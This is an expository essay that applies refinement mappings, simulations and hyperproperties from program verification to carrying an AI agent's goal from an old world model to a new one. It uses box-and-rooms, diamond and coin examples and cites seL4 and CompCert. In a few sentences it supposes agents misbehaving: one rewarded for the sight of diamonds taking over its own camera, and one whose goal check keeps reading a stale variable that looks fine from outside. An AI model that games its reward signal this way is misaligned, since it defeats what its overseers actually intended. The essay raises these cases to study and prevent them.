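# Refinement mappings as a model for carrying an AI system's goals from one world model to another

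## What does it mean to carry a goal from one world model to another?

A refinement mapping is a function from the states of a detailed system to the states of a simpler one. Computer scientists use such functions to prove that a program does only what its specification allows. The program is the detailed system, the specification is the simpler one, and the function maps each state the program can reach to the corresponding state in the specification. A similar function appears in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Someone may define an AI agent's goal using one description of the world, and the agent may later replace that description with a better one. The terms of the goal then need a meaning in the new description, and the obvious way to supply it is a function from new states to old ones.

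*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes such an agent as facing an "ontological crisis". Its example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the goal does too. If the agent adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear in its model at all. The agent then makes better predictions, but its model no longer defines the quantity it was supposed to control.

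### World models, states and goals

"Ontology" in this literature is the computer scientist's word for the way a system represents reality, and has little to do with the philosophical study of what exists. The commoner term now is "world model". Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, define one as an internal predictive model of how an environment changes over time and how those changes depend on an agent's actions. They write it as a probability distribution:

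p(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

The model takes the current state sₜ and an action aₜ and assigns probabilities to the next state, the next observation and the reward. The state summarizes what the model needs to predict the future. The agent often cannot observe the state and has to infer it from past observations and actions.

People use the term "world model" loosely, though. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, report heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about. Their own definition requires only that a network represent the current state of the world, not the effects of actions. The fuller sense, which includes states, the entities in them and the laws of change, is more useful for discussing goals because an agent uses the laws of change to plan.

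A world model without probabilities, which records only which changes are possible, is a state machine. *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988), the classic paper on the method, defines a state machine as a set of states, a subset of those states in which the system may start, and a set of allowed steps from one state to the next. A behaviour is the sequence of states in one complete run. *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (Lamport, 2026) gives the example of Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger. Starting from 12 and 16, its behaviour is (12, 16), (12, 4), (8, 4), (4, 4).

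De Blanc treats a goal as a utility function U, which assigns a number to every state of the model, with higher numbers for better states. A programmer who writes U by hand has to understand those states. We can safely assume that programmers understand a model they designed, but it is doubtful that they understand one the agent learned from experience, so the problem starts when the agent learns. The old model is the one in which somebody stated the goal, and the new model is the one that replaces it.

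### A box and two rooms

A robot looks after a box in a building with two rooms, A and B. Its old model has exactly two states, "box in A" and "box in B". The box may start in either, and at each moment it either stays where it is or goes through the door to the other room. The goal is to have the box in room B:

U(A) = 0, U(B) = 1

Then the robot gets better sensors and learns a new model, in which a state x is a pair of coordinates (e, n), where the centre of the box is e metres east and n metres north of the building's south-west corner. The floor is 10 metres by 4, and the robot can shift the box by at most 20 centimetres at a time. The model has no rooms, only positions and the steps between them. Some nearby positions have no direct step between them because a thin wall runs north to south at e = 5, with a doorway in the middle. U is defined only for the states A and B, so it gives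 no score to a state such as (7.2, 1.6).

The repair is a map φ from positions to rooms:

φ(e, n) = A if e < 5, and B if e ≥ 5

To score a position, first find the room, then score the room. This gives the pulled-back goal, U(φ(x)), a utility function on the new model built out of the old one. Here it equals 1 when e is at least 5 and 0 otherwise. A short run through the doorway looks like this:

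| Moment | New state x = (e, n) | φ(x) | U(φ(x)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4.7, 2) | A | 0 |
| 2 | (4.9, 2) | A | 0 |
| 3 | (5.1, 2) | B | 1 |
| 4 | (5.3, 2) | B | 1 |

The third column, A, A, B, B, is a behaviour the old model allows. φ is more than a labelling of the floor because, roughly, it maps every behaviour of the new model to a behaviour the old model allows. The next section gives the exact conditions.

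In this toy example, φ sends every position in the eastern half of the floor to B. That set of positions is called the fibre of B. The pulled-back goal gives every point in a fibre the same score, so a box in the middle of room B and a box whose centre is one centimetre past the threshold both score 1, because the old model represents both positions as B. If the owner wanted the box clear of the door, U never included that preference, and φ cannot add it.

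The choice of cutoff can also cause problems. If the box is 60 centimetres wide, someone could reasonably count it as in room B only when all of it is there, and put the boundary at e = 5.3 instead of e = 5. Both maps turn every run of the new model into a permitted run of the old one, and they disagree only on a strip 30 centimetres wide. But a robot that saves effort will put the box down as soon as the goal counts as met. Under the first map that happens right at e = 5, inside the strip, so optimisation leads the robot to the few states where the choice of map matters.

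### Why the map runs from new to old

We carry the goal from the old model to the new one, but φ maps new states to old ones. This is because U assigns a number to each old state. To apply U to a new state, we first have to convert it to an old one.

A function ψ in the opposite direction, from rooms to positions, would have to send room B to a single position, say the middle of the room, (7.5, 2). Only that position and the one ψ picks in room A would then get a score, and every other point on the floor would have none. Because the new model makes more distinctions than the old one, a function from old to new has to pick one detailed state out of many. A function from new to old avoids this problem because it only discards the extra detail.

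Lamport describes the same reversal in program verification as two views of one mapping. A refinement mapping takes states of the detailed program to states of the abstract one, and it also turns formulas about the abstract program into formulas about the detailed one by substitution. In the book's example, the abstract program adds two whole numbers, and the detailed program stores each number as a list of digits with the last digit first, so the list 3, 2 stands for 23. Any formula about the numbers becomes a formula about lists when each number is replaced by "the number this list stands for". Lamport shows that the two views are equivalent, meaning that the translated formula holds of a detailed behaviour exactly when the original formula holds of the abstract behaviour that the mapping sends it to.

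In the box example, the goal is the formula "room = B". Replacing "room" with "A if e < 5, otherwise B" and simplifying gives "e ≥ 5". The mapping takes states of the detailed model to states of the coarser one, and the substitution carries the goal in the opposite direction.

Programmers learn about the same kind of mapping in introductory courses. MIT's *Abstraction Functions & Rep Invariants* (2022), a course reading on software construction, defines an abstraction function from the values a program stores to the values they stand for. It notes that several stored values often stand for the same thing and that some stand for nothing. Similarly, the φ above is undefined for a box that somebody has carried out to the yard. In the main example in the paper by Li and colleagues, a robot vacuum cleaner works in a real living room, and a function also written φ maps the state of the room to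 a simplified floor plan.

### Why a check of today's goal needs the map

Suppose an auditor proves that every plan the robot would adopt under its old model ends with the box in room B. The robot then starts planning over coordinates. The proof refers only to rooms, so nothing follows about where the box will go until somebody supplies φ and shows that the robot now maximises U(φ(x)). In the meantime, the robot's software may well keep running and reading a "room" variable that the new model no longer updates, which could look fine from the outside for a while. *Ontological Crisis*, an Alignment Forum wiki entry, warns more generally that a change of ontology could go undetected until it goes wrong.

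*Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, an alignment reference site that Eliezer Yudkowsky started, works through a more elaborate case. An agent's goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Its model of chemistry represents each carbon atom as an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms bonded to it, and its utility function counts the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others of type 6. The agent then gets evidence for nuclear physics. A sensible agent would decide that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons and carry on. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and says nobody has a formula for it. But suppose the agent can only consider hypotheses in which everything is made of classical atoms. Its simplest explanation of the quantum experiments is then a vast computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results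 to the agent's camera. The agent therefore tries to make diamonds in the imagined universe that contains this computer.

Arbital expects the problem to arise long before an agent discovers new physics, because the agent is likely to find a more efficient way to *represent* diamonds well before it learns anything new about what they are. In the box example, too, the building stayed the same and only the description changed. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis, observed that designers could so far avoid the issue by stepping in manually, since they controlled the representation. That is less reassuring when training produces the representation, as it does in most of the systems that Zidan and colleagues survey.

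An agent's goal can be defined on what it perceives, which avoids the need for translation because camera pixels and reward signals keep their format when the model behind them changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, since people care about effects on the environment and any signal is only a proxy for them. An agent rewarded for the sight of diamonds may do best by taking over its own camera. A goal about the box or the diamonds themselves still has to be translated from the old model to the new one.

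### A theorem worth borrowing, and three doubts

We look to program verification because it already moves proven facts between levels of description. An invariant is a statement that holds in every state of every run. For example, "the greatest common divisor of the two numbers is 4" is an invariant in the run of Euclid's algorithm above. Lamport proves that if a detailed program implements an abstract one under a refinement mapping, then every invariant of the abstract program, once translated through the mapping, is an invariant of the detailed program. Suppose the box starts in room B and the door is locked, so that the old model has no step from B to A. Then "the box is in room B" is an invariant. If φ sends every starting position in the new model to B, and every new step to something the old model allows, then the translated invariant, "e ≥ 5", always holds in the new model, without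 a new proof in coordinates. A utility function ranks states, whereas an invariant excludes some, but both are functions of old states, so the same substitution translates both. It would be convenient if an agent could carry its verified goal to a new model in this way.

Carrying a goal over might fail because there may be no map from the new model to the old one. Suppose the robot's goal is instead to return the box to the room where it started, and its old model keeps track of that room. If the new model stores only the box's current position, no function of that position can recover where the box began. The same problem arises with correct programs. Abadi and Lamport describe a specification that keeps a full running clock but displays only its last binary digit. A program that just shows 0 and 1 in turn implements it correctly, but no function of a single digit gives the time. Their remedy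 is to add a variable to the program that records the missing history. It is far less clear how anyone would do this to a model that a neural network has learned. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that two models can make exactly the same predictions with radically different internal structures. But they also cite evidence that humans and neural networks largely converge on the same concepts in practice, and they prove conditions under which one model's hidden variables must be a function of another's.

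If a map exists, there may be several, and the two models may not determine which one is right. In the original example, we could swap the rooms, so that φ sends the eastern half of the floor to A and the western half to B. Every step of the new model would still match a step of the old one, because the old model treats its two rooms exactly alike, but the robot would now work to keep the box out of room B. In the MIT reading, a program stores a set of letters as the string "acgg", which could mean the letters a, c and g, or the ranges a to c and g to g, which also include b. The programmer picks one interpretation and writes it down next to the code, but a learned model may have no author who can say which interpretation is intended.

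The remaining doubt is that pulling a goal back through φ relies on the old model to define what matters, even though the agent dropped that model because it was wrong, or at least crude. A diamond maximiser that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which is heavier than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, counts as carbon. The old model had only one kind of carbon, so it doesn't settle the question. Arbital argues that such a decision is itself a value judgement, and compares it with asking how far people's concern for persons extends to chimpanzees. Pärnpuu gives the starker case of a "warrantless goal", such as an instruction to find the speaker's sister when the speaker has no sister. An accurate φ maps no state of the new model to "sister found", so the pulled-back goal gives every state the same score, and the agent has no reason to prefer one plan to another.

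## How does program verification prove that a detailed system implements an abstract one?

Programmers often store data in an awkward form because it is faster, but still think about it in a more natural one. Robin Milner noticed this at Swansea in 1970. His example was a program that replaces every occurrence of a given character in one piece of text with a second piece of text. Replacing "o" in "foo" with "bar", for instance, gives "fbarbar". The program worked on arrays of characters, but anyone checking it would think about strings of text. Milner proposed to spell out the correspondence between the arrays and the strings, and then to show that the real program simulates "the ideal program that never got written". *where simulation came from* (2025), a blog post about the search for Milner's handwritten memo, includes the diagram of the two programs side by side.

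Milner published the definition a year later, in *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs* (1971). Programs that simulate each other count as equivalent, and what they have in common approximates the algorithm they all carry out. Lamport and Merz (2017), in *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+*, trace the abstraction function, which MIT still teaches, to Hoare's *Proof of correctness of data representations* (1972). Hoare thanked others for the original ideas. Abadi and Lamport's 1988 paper, with a journal version in 1991, deals with systems that do several things at once and may never stop. People already used refinement mappings for such systems, and the paper added a theorem about when a mapping exists.

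### The four conditions

A program that computes one answer and stops is easy to specify by stating which answer belongs to each input. For a system that keeps running, such as a lift controller, the specification has to define which behaviours are acceptable. Part of each state is visible to an outside observer, and the rest is internal bookkeeping. The detailed system implements the abstract one if every visible behaviour of the detailed system is also a visible behaviour of the abstract one, which may allow others as well.

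Abadi and Lamport call a function φ from detailed states to abstract states a refinement mapping if it meets four conditions:

1. φ leaves the visible part of every state unchanged.
2. φ sends every initial state of the detailed system to an initial state of the abstract one.
3. Whenever the detailed system can step from s to t, either the abstract system can step from φ(s) to φ(t), or φ(s) = φ(t).
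4. φ sends every complete behaviour of the detailed system to one that meets the abstract system's liveness requirement, which says what must happen eventually.

The step condition allows "no change" because detailed systems usually take more steps than abstract ones. *Prophecy Made Simple* (Lamport and Merz, 2022) gives the example of a clock that shows only the hour. A clock that also shows minutes implements it, but the minute display changes 59 times while the hour stays the same, and each of those steps must map to no change in the hour clock. In the box example, moving the box from (4.7, 2) to (4.9, 2) keeps it in room A, so that step also maps to no change.

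The liveness condition rules out a system that takes only allowed steps but never makes the required progress. Suppose the old model of the building also requires that the box eventually reach room B. A robot that nudges the box back and forth inside room A forever meets the other three conditions, since every nudge maps to no change in the old model, but it fails the liveness condition because it never delivers the box.

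The two models in the box example share no visible quantity, so the condition on visible parts could not rule out the map with the rooms swapped. Suppose both models included a lamp that is lit exactly when the box is in room B. The swapped map would then send a position in the eastern half, with the lamp on, to "box in A, lamp on", which is not a state in the old model.

### Why single steps are enough

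Any run of the detailed system is a sequence of states s₁, s₂, s₃, …. The condition on initial states guarantees that φ(s₁) is a state in which the abstract system may start. The step condition guarantees that going from each φ(sᵢ) to φ(sᵢ₊₁) is either an allowed abstract step or no change. So the sequence φ(s₁), φ(s₂), φ(s₃), … is a run that the abstract state machine can produce. Since φ doesn't change the visible part of the state, an observer sees the same thing in both runs. This argument is ordinary mathematical induction, and it never requires examining a whole run.

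Checking individual steps takes far less work than checking whole runs. If we round positions in the box example to the nearest centimetre, the floor has about 400,000 of them. The robot can move the box at most 20 centimetres per step, so each position has at most 1,257 possible next positions, including the current one. That makes roughly half a billion steps, which a computer can check easily. By contrast, there are more than 10²⁵⁰ runs of 100 steps from a single starting point. If the set of states is infinite, a prover can group the steps by kind, such as "receive an input" and "produce an output", and prove one formula for each kind.

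A failed check also shows where the two models disagree. In the example of the box behind the locked door, if the wall has a hatch that the old model's designer forgot, the proof fails at the steps that go through the hatch. Retrenchment, a weakened form of refinement, lets an engineer write such exceptions into the theorem.

Liveness is harder to prove, because no single step shows that something will eventually happen. Abadi and Lamport point out that φ still acts on one state at a time, which often allows a step-by-step argument. Such an argument uses a whole number that keeps falling and cannot go below zero, such as the remaining distance to room B in centimetres. The method covers only claims about individual runs. A claim about the whole set of runs, such as secrecy, is a hyperproperty and needs more than this method.

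### Two systems that behave alike, with a map in only one direction

*Revisiting Auxiliary Variables* (Merz, 2017), a talk on joint work with Lamport, compares two systems that look identical from outside. Both take in whole numbers one at a time and display the largest so far. Only the display, *max*, is visible. This report calls the two systems the "archive" and the "scoreboard".

| | Archive | Scoreboard |
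|---|---|---|
| Internal state | the set *inp* of all inputs, and the last input | the last input |
| At the start | *inp* is empty, *max* is −∞ | *max* is −∞ |
| On input x | add x to *inp*, then set *max* to the largest element of *inp* | set *max* to x if x is larger than *max*, otherwise leave it |

The obvious mapping from the archive to the scoreboard drops the set and keeps everything else. The step condition nearly holds, but it fails when *inp* is {3, 9} and *max* is 5. On input 7, the archive would display 9, while the scoreboard, starting from 5, would display 7. The archive can never reach that state, because *max* would already be 9, but the step condition as written covers unreachable states too.

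The remedy is to first prove an invariant, here that *max* always equals the largest element of *inp*. This holds at the start, with the largest element of the empty set taken to be −∞, and every input preserves it. The prover then has to check only steps between states that satisfy the invariant, and for those the two displays agree. Lynch and Vaandrager (1995) note in their survey *Forward and Backward Simulations* that real proofs almost always start with a collection of invariants.

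There is no refinement mapping in the other direction, from the scoreboard to the archive. The scoreboard ends up in the same state whether it receives only 9 or 3 and then 9, with 9 as both its maximum and its last input. Each input changes the display, so the archive has to take a real step each time, and it ends with {9} in the first case and {3, 9} in the second. A function can send the scoreboard's state to only one of these. Yet the scoreboard does implement the archive, because nobody watching the displays could tell the two apart. This is why Merz concludes that refinement mappings alone are an incomplete proof method.

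The standard repair is to add a history variable h to the scoreboard. It starts as the empty set and collects each input as it arrives. No other part of the scoreboard depends on h, so adding it doesn't affect the display. φ can now take the archive's set to be the value of h, and all the conditions hold. Lamport and Merz do the same for a server that answers each number with "Hi", "Lo", "Both" or "None", according to whether it is the largest so far, the smallest, both or neither. One version of the server stores every input, and the other stores only the largest and smallest. The history variable is used only in the proof, so it doesn't have to be built into the actual program.

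Suppose the archive is an agent's old model, the scoreboard is its new one, and the goal is for at least five different numbers to come in. The new model predicts the display perfectly but no longer records how many different numbers have come in, just as a model that stores only the box's current position doesn't record the room where it started. The scoreboard leaves out the set because the display doesn't depend on it. A learning process that keeps only what helps predict observations would leave it out too, so better prediction doesn't prevent the loss of information the goal needs.

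The repair also requires more of an agent than of a verifier. A proof only requires that h could have been recorded, but an agent that scores its states by U(φ(x, h)) needs the actual value of h, so something must keep the log. The log has to start before the old model is replaced, since one that starts later cannot recover the earlier inputs.

### When the abstract system decides too early

A mapping can also fail because the abstract system makes a choice sooner than necessary. In Abadi and Lamport's example, a system displays ten arbitrary values in a row. One specification requires the system to choose all ten before it shows any, and the other has it choose each value as it shows it. Both allow the same visible behavior, but the first system's internal state contains all ten values from the start, and no function of the second system's state can supply values it has not yet chosen.

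A coin under a cup is a single-value version of this. In the old model, the coin is already heads or tails up before someone lifts the cup. In the new model, the coin has no face until the cup is lifted. An observer sees a cup and then heads or tails in both models. The function φ has to map the new state "cup down" to either "cup down, heads underneath" or "cup down, tails underneath". If φ maps it to heads, the new model's step from "cup down" to a visible tails has no counterpart in the old model, and mapping it to tails fails in the same way. A history variable doesn't help, because the past is the same whichever face appears.

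A prophecy variable, introduced in 1988, holds a guess about the future. When the cup goes down, a variable p takes the value heads or tails, and the modified model then allows only the outcome that agrees with p. φ reads the hidden face from p. Adding p removes no visible behaviour, because for every run some guess is right. Lamport and Merz explain that a run with an impossible guess halts. If the original system may halt, this adds no new behaviour, and if it may not, the liveness requirement excludes the run.

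According to Lamport's note on the Abadi and Lamport paper, Jim Saxe found a simple case that history variables could not handle and devised a more complicated kind of mapping for it. Lamport saw that ordinary mappings would still work if one added a variable that predicts future steps instead of recording past ones.

The need for prediction comes up in working algorithms too. Lamport and Merz discuss one in which several writers each own a slot of memory, and a reader has to return the contents of all the slots as they stood at a single instant. The reader can read only one slot at a time, so it goes through all of them repeatedly until two passes in a row agree. Suppose there are two slots, both containing "old". The reader has finished its first pass and has reread slot 1 when writer 1 changes that slot to "new".

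If slot 2 is still old when the reader reaches it, the two passes match and the reader returns "old, old", so the instant of the reading must have come before writer 1's change. If writer 2 changes slot 2 before the reader reaches it, the passes differ and the reader continues, eventually returning "new, new", so the instant came after both changes. When writer 1 acts, the reading must be either in the past or in the future in the abstract model, but the algorithm's current state does not determine which.

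For goals, this is worse than missing history. Merz stresses that a prophecy variable only has to make sense in a proof, so nobody needs to be able to construct one. But an agent whose goal is "heads under the cup" would need the actual value of p while the cup is down, and in the new model that value doesn't exist yet. The agent could average the utility over both guesses, or wait and score the whole run afterwards. Either might be sensible, but neither is the same as looking up U for the present state, and somebody would have to choose between them.

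### Forward and backward simulation

One can avoid the extra variables by using a relation instead of a function, so that one detailed state may correspond to several abstract states, called its partners. Lynch and Vaandrager define two kinds of these relations, called simulations, which differ in the direction one checks each step.

In a forward simulation, every initial detailed state has an initial partner. If the detailed system can step from s to t, then from *every* partner of s the abstract system can reach *some* partner of t. In a backward simulation, every detailed state has a partner, and all the partners of an initial state are initial. If the detailed system can step from s to t, then the abstract system can reach *every* partner of t from *some* partner of s. In both cases the visible events must match, but the abstract system may take any number of internal steps, including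 none.

The scoreboard needs only a forward simulation, which relates each scoreboard state to every archive state with the same last input and the same maximum. Whichever of these states the archive is in, adding x to its set gives the right new maximum, so each scoreboard step has a matching archive step. The relation does not determine which set is the real one, but that doesn't matter for a proof about displays.

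In the coin example, suppose the new model's "cup down" state has two partners in the old model, one for each hidden face. A forward check fails because when the new model shows tails, the partner with heads underneath has no matching step. A backward check succeeds because it starts from the visible tails, which the old model can reach from the partner with tails underneath. The old model can reach both partners from the state before the toss.

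Lynch and Vaandrager prove that a forward simulation is equivalent to adding a history variable and then using a refinement mapping, and that a backward simulation is equivalent to adding a prophecy variable and then using a refinement mapping. If one refinement mapping leads from system 1 to system 2 and another from system 2 to system 3, their composition is a refinement mapping from system 1 to system 3. An agent that replaces its model twice could therefore carry its goal along as U(φ₁(φ₂(x))), if both maps exist.

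A relation works less well than a function for carrying goals over, however, because the pulled-back goal needs a single old state to score. If a new state's partners have different utilities, the simulation still proves that the new model behaves acceptably, but it leaves U undefined for that state. In the scoreboard example, if the goal is five different numbers, a state with maximum 9 has some partners that meet the goal and some that don't.

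### The completeness theorem

Lamport had a hunch that adding history and prophecy variables would always be enough to make a refinement mapping exist, and asked Abadi to look into it. According to the note on the Abadi and Lamport paper, Abadi came back a few weeks later with a proof that required some conditions Lamport had not suspected. The theorem says that if a detailed system implements an abstract one and three conditions hold, then one can add a history variable and a prophecy variable to the detailed system, without changing its visible behaviour, so that a refinement mapping exists.

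*Machine closure* requires every finite run of the detailed system that follows the rules for single steps to be the beginning of some complete run that also meets the liveness requirement. *Eternity Variables to Prove Simulation of Specifications* (Hesselink, 2014) gives a program that violates this condition. A number starts at 0. Whenever it is 0, the program replaces it with any positive number, and otherwise the program subtracts 2. The liveness requirement is that the number return to 0 infinitely often. The step rules let the program pick 3, but from there the number goes to 1, −1, −3 and so on, and never returns to 0. So the liveness requirement rules out odd picks, which the step rules should have done.

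*Finite invisible nondeterminism* requires that, after any finite stretch of the abstract system's visible behaviour, there are only finitely many possibilities for what has happened inside it. Lynch and Vaandrager give an example of what can go wrong without this condition. One machine ticks forever. Another internally picks a whole number, ticks that many times and stops. Both machines can produce any finite series of ticks, and there is even a backward simulation from the first to the second. But only the first can tick forever, so it does not implement the second. With infinitely many hidden choices, matching every finite run does not guarantee a match for an infinite one.

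*Internal continuity*, also a condition on the abstract system, requires that any forbidden complete run be recognizable as forbidden from either its visible part or some finite portion of the run. Abadi and Lamport's counterexample is a counter with a hidden bit, fixed at the start, which is true exactly when the counter will eventually stop. A run that counts forever with the bit set to true is forbidden, but its visible part is allowed because the counter can count forever when the bit is false. Every finite portion is also allowed, since the counter might still stop later. To set the bit correctly, a prophecy variable would have to predict an infinite future.

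Later work removed most of these conditions. Hesselink objected to the finiteness requirement because a proof about a database may involve guessing a transaction's number, and there is no reasonable limit on the number of transactions. Hesselink's eternity variables each take a value before the run starts and keep it. They need neither machine closure nor finite invisible nondeterminism, and they weaken internal continuity to the requirement that the abstract system may stand still forever whenever the detailed one may. Lamport and Merz need none of the three conditions. They use a new kind of prophecy variable, along with variables that add idle steps where the detailed system runs too fast for the abstract one. They assume only that the language is expressive enough.

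The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the general proof by Lamport and Merz uses a history variable that records the entire run so far and a prophecy variable that guesses the rest of it. Once the state contains the whole run, it is unsurprising that a function can find the matching abstract state. Lamport and Merz warn that using this construction in practice would defeat the purpose of the method, which is to avoid reasoning about whole runs. The theorem guarantees even less for an agent's goal. It assumes that the new model already implements the old one, and the map it provides works only on states that include a past the agent may not have stored and a future it cannot know.

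### What it takes in practice

Finding the mapping and the invariants is the creative part of the proof. Lamport and Merz admit that they never managed to define the prophecy variables of 1988 for a realistic example, because it is hard to reason backward from the future. For the algorithm with the memory slots, they put a third system between the algorithm and its specification. This middle system stores every set of values that the slots have held since a reading began, and returns any one of them when the reading ends. Proving that the algorithm implements the middle system takes only a history variable. A prophecy variable is then used to prove that the middle system implements the original specification, and both of these are simpler than the algorithm.

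For specifications in TLA+, Lamport's specification language, a program called TLC can check a mapping exhaustively once the user replaces the infinite set of whole numbers with a small finite one. This finds many mistakes with little effort before anyone attempts a full proof, which a separate tool can check.

Two projects from the 2000s show how much work it takes to write full proofs by hand. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what all the others may do, and *where simulation came from* cites it as an industrial-strength case of Milner's idea. Its proof has two stages, from an abstract specification to a more detailed one and from there to the C code. Its developers reported in 2009 that the kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and the proof some 200,000 lines, or about 23 for each line of C. The proof took around 20 person-years, nearly half of which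 went into tools and methods. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C into machine code, and its proof shows that the translated program does only what the original allows. This proof is also a chain of simulation proofs, one for each stage of the translation. Xavier Leroy, who led the project, estimated that the compiler and its proof came to about 42,000 lines and took three person-years.

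Those figures are old and don't indicate how much work such a proof would take today. Milner wrote in 1970 that proving such programs correct was "certainly too hard for complete mechanisation at present", apart from trivial cases. In 2026, AI systems write long formal proofs that a computer then checks, including proofs of research-level mathematics. Refinement should suit them well, because a mapping or an invariant is hard to find but easy to test. A wrong one fails at a definite step, so the AI system can see what to fix. The proof can be trusted regardless of who wrote it, because the checker applies the same rules to every proof.

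People still have to settle what the theorem is about. Both systems need formal descriptions that specify their states, initial states and steps. For seL4, the detailed system was C code, which already has a fairly precise meaning. An agent's detailed system would be a learned world model, and a trained network does not come with a list of states or a rule for its steps. An AI system could draft both descriptions, but a proof checker cannot check whether a draft describes what the AI system's users care about.

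Before the proof can begin, the designers also have to state how to read the visible part of each state. Abadi and Lamport give the example of a register that starts at −3 in the abstract specification and at the bits 1111100 in the detailed one. Those bits mean −3 in ones' complement, an old convention for negative numbers, but −4 in the convention that nearly all computers use now. Whether the detailed system is correct therefore depends on which convention its designers had in mind.

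## Which properties survive refinement?

A refinement mapping φ turns every behaviour of the detailed system into one that the abstract system allows. How much this proves depends on the property. Trace properties, which a single behaviour either has or lacks, are the easiest to carry over. "The box never enters room A" is a trace property because one run is enough to tell whether the box did. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) treats a trace property as the set P of all behaviours that have it, so a system has the property when all its behaviours are in P.

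Let S be the set of abstract behaviours, and let φ(D) be the set we get by applying φ to every state of every detailed behaviour. The mapping guarantees that φ(D) lies inside S, and the proof about the abstract system shows that S lies inside P:

φ(D) ⊆ S ⊆ P

So every detailed behaviour, read through φ, has the property, and nobody has to prove it again in the new model.

A property survives refinement only if it doesn't count steps. A robot that plans over rooms might always get the box to room B within three steps. In a model that uses coordinates, crossing room A can take 25 shifts of 20 centimetres, and the refinement mapping φ maps nearly all of them to no change in the room model. A goal with a deadline therefore has to refer to a clock that both models contain.

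### Avoiding and achieving

Clarkson and Schneider, following earlier work, divide trace properties into two basic kinds. A safety property rules out some bad thing that an observer could detect in finite time and no later event could repair. In their example, a program must not write to the network after it has read a file. A liveness property requires some good thing that remains possible whatever has happened so far, such as an eventual response to every request. Every trace property combines a safety property with a liveness property.

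Avoidance goals are safety properties. If the box starts in room B and nobody else touches it, a robot that never moves will satisfy "never let the box leave room B", along with every other prohibition that holds at the start. Only the liveness condition can rule out this robot or the one that nudges the box back and forth forever.

"The box eventually reaches room B" is a liveness property, so it needs the liveness condition too. It is also a weak requirement, because a robot that hasn't delivered the box after a year may still do so. The owner would probably prefer "within ten minutes". If the clock is part of the state, that is a safety property, since a missed deadline is visible after ten minutes and can't be undone. But someone still has to prove that the clock in the model keeps running, which is a liveness property.

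### The secrecy paradox

Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that holds a secret bit h and outputs 0, 1 or h, and nothing determines which. The security policy requires that the possible outputs not depend on h. The system satisfies this policy because 0 and 1 are both possible whatever h is. A programmer could implement this specification with a program that always outputs h.

| Secret | Output | In the specification | In the implementation |
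|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | possible | always |
| 0 | 1 | possible | never |
| 1 | 0 | possible | never |
| 1 | 1 | possible | always |

The specification allows everything the implementation does, so the function that leaves each state unchanged is a refinement mapping. But anyone who sees the implementation's output now knows the secret. Each run is allowed on its own; for example, the specification allows a secret of 1 with an output of 1. The secret leaks because the implementation leaves out other runs the specification allows, in which the same output occurs with a different secret.

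The same thing could happen with the box. Suppose the neighbours can see through the windows which room the box is in, and the owner doesn't want them to know whether she is home. The old model allows the box to be in either room, whether she is home or out. After switching to the new model, the robot keeps the box in A when she is home and in B when she is out, perhaps so that she doesn't trip over it. Every run still maps to an allowed run of the old model, but the neighbours can now tell when she is out.

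In refinement, "the output may be 0 or 1" means that the programmer is free to choose, but secrecy requires it to mean that an observer must be unable to predict the result.

Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term hyperproperty for requirements like this one. A trace property is a set of acceptable behaviours, while a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable *systems*, each of which is itself a set of behaviours. For example, "the mean response time in each run is below one second" is a trace property, but "the mean response time over all runs is below one second" is a hyperproperty. Suppose a specification allows two runs, one with a response after 0.2 seconds and one after 1.6 seconds, so that the mean is 0.9 seconds. An implementation that has only the slow run refines the specification, but its mean is 1.6 seconds, so it does not satisfy the hyperproperty.

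Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement preserves exactly those hyperproperties that are subset-closed, meaning that if a set of behaviours satisfies the hyperproperty, so does every subset of it. One example is observational determinism, which requires that any two runs that start out looking the same to a public observer continue to look the same. Refinement preserves it because removing runs can't create a pair that violates this requirement.

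Some requirements of equal treatment have this form. Suppose a robot fetches boxes for tenants and must give the same service to any two who make the same request, whatever their nationality. This requirement applies to every pair of runs, so it survives refinement. A requirement that the robot serve tenants of two nationalities equally often does not survive, because an implementation could drop some of the runs in which one group gets its boxes.

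A verifier can check a claim about pairs of runs by running two copies of the system side by side and proving an ordinary property of the combination. Clarkson and Schneider prove that this works, with k copies, for any safety hyperproperty whose violations always show up in at most k finite runs. Lamport and Schneider (2021) extend the technique in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* to a larger class that includes the security conditions they had come across. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys logics made for checking such claims.

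### What the seL4 team did about secrecy

Murray and Sewell point out in *Above and beyond* that the 2009 refinement proof for the seL4 kernel left open whether the abstract specification was secure. The seL4 team then set out to prove that the kernel can keep information from flowing where it shouldn't. The kernel divides a computer into partitions, and a policy lists which partitions may send information to which others.

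Murray, Matichuk and colleagues needed a security property that they could prove of the specification and then carry down to the C code. *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels* presents one that compares pairs of states that look the same to a partition and to the scheduler. If the partition now running may send information to the first partition, the two states must also look the same to the running one. When the same event occurs in both states, every possible result from one must look the same to the first partition as every possible result from the other. Refinement can only remove possible results, so the property also holds of the implementation.

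The condition is strict because, when the two states are identical, it requires all possible results of a single step to look the same to every partition. So the specification can't leave open any choice that a partition could observe, because an implementation might make that choice based on a secret. The specification of the system that outputs 0, 1 or h already fails this condition.

seL4's specification did contain visible choices, because its writers had left out details that the C code used to make decisions. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, the report on the finished proof, put the cost of removing them at about 23 person-months, out of 51 for the whole project. They still thought it worthwhile, since they estimated that working on the specification took about a tenth of the effort of proving the same thing directly about the C code.

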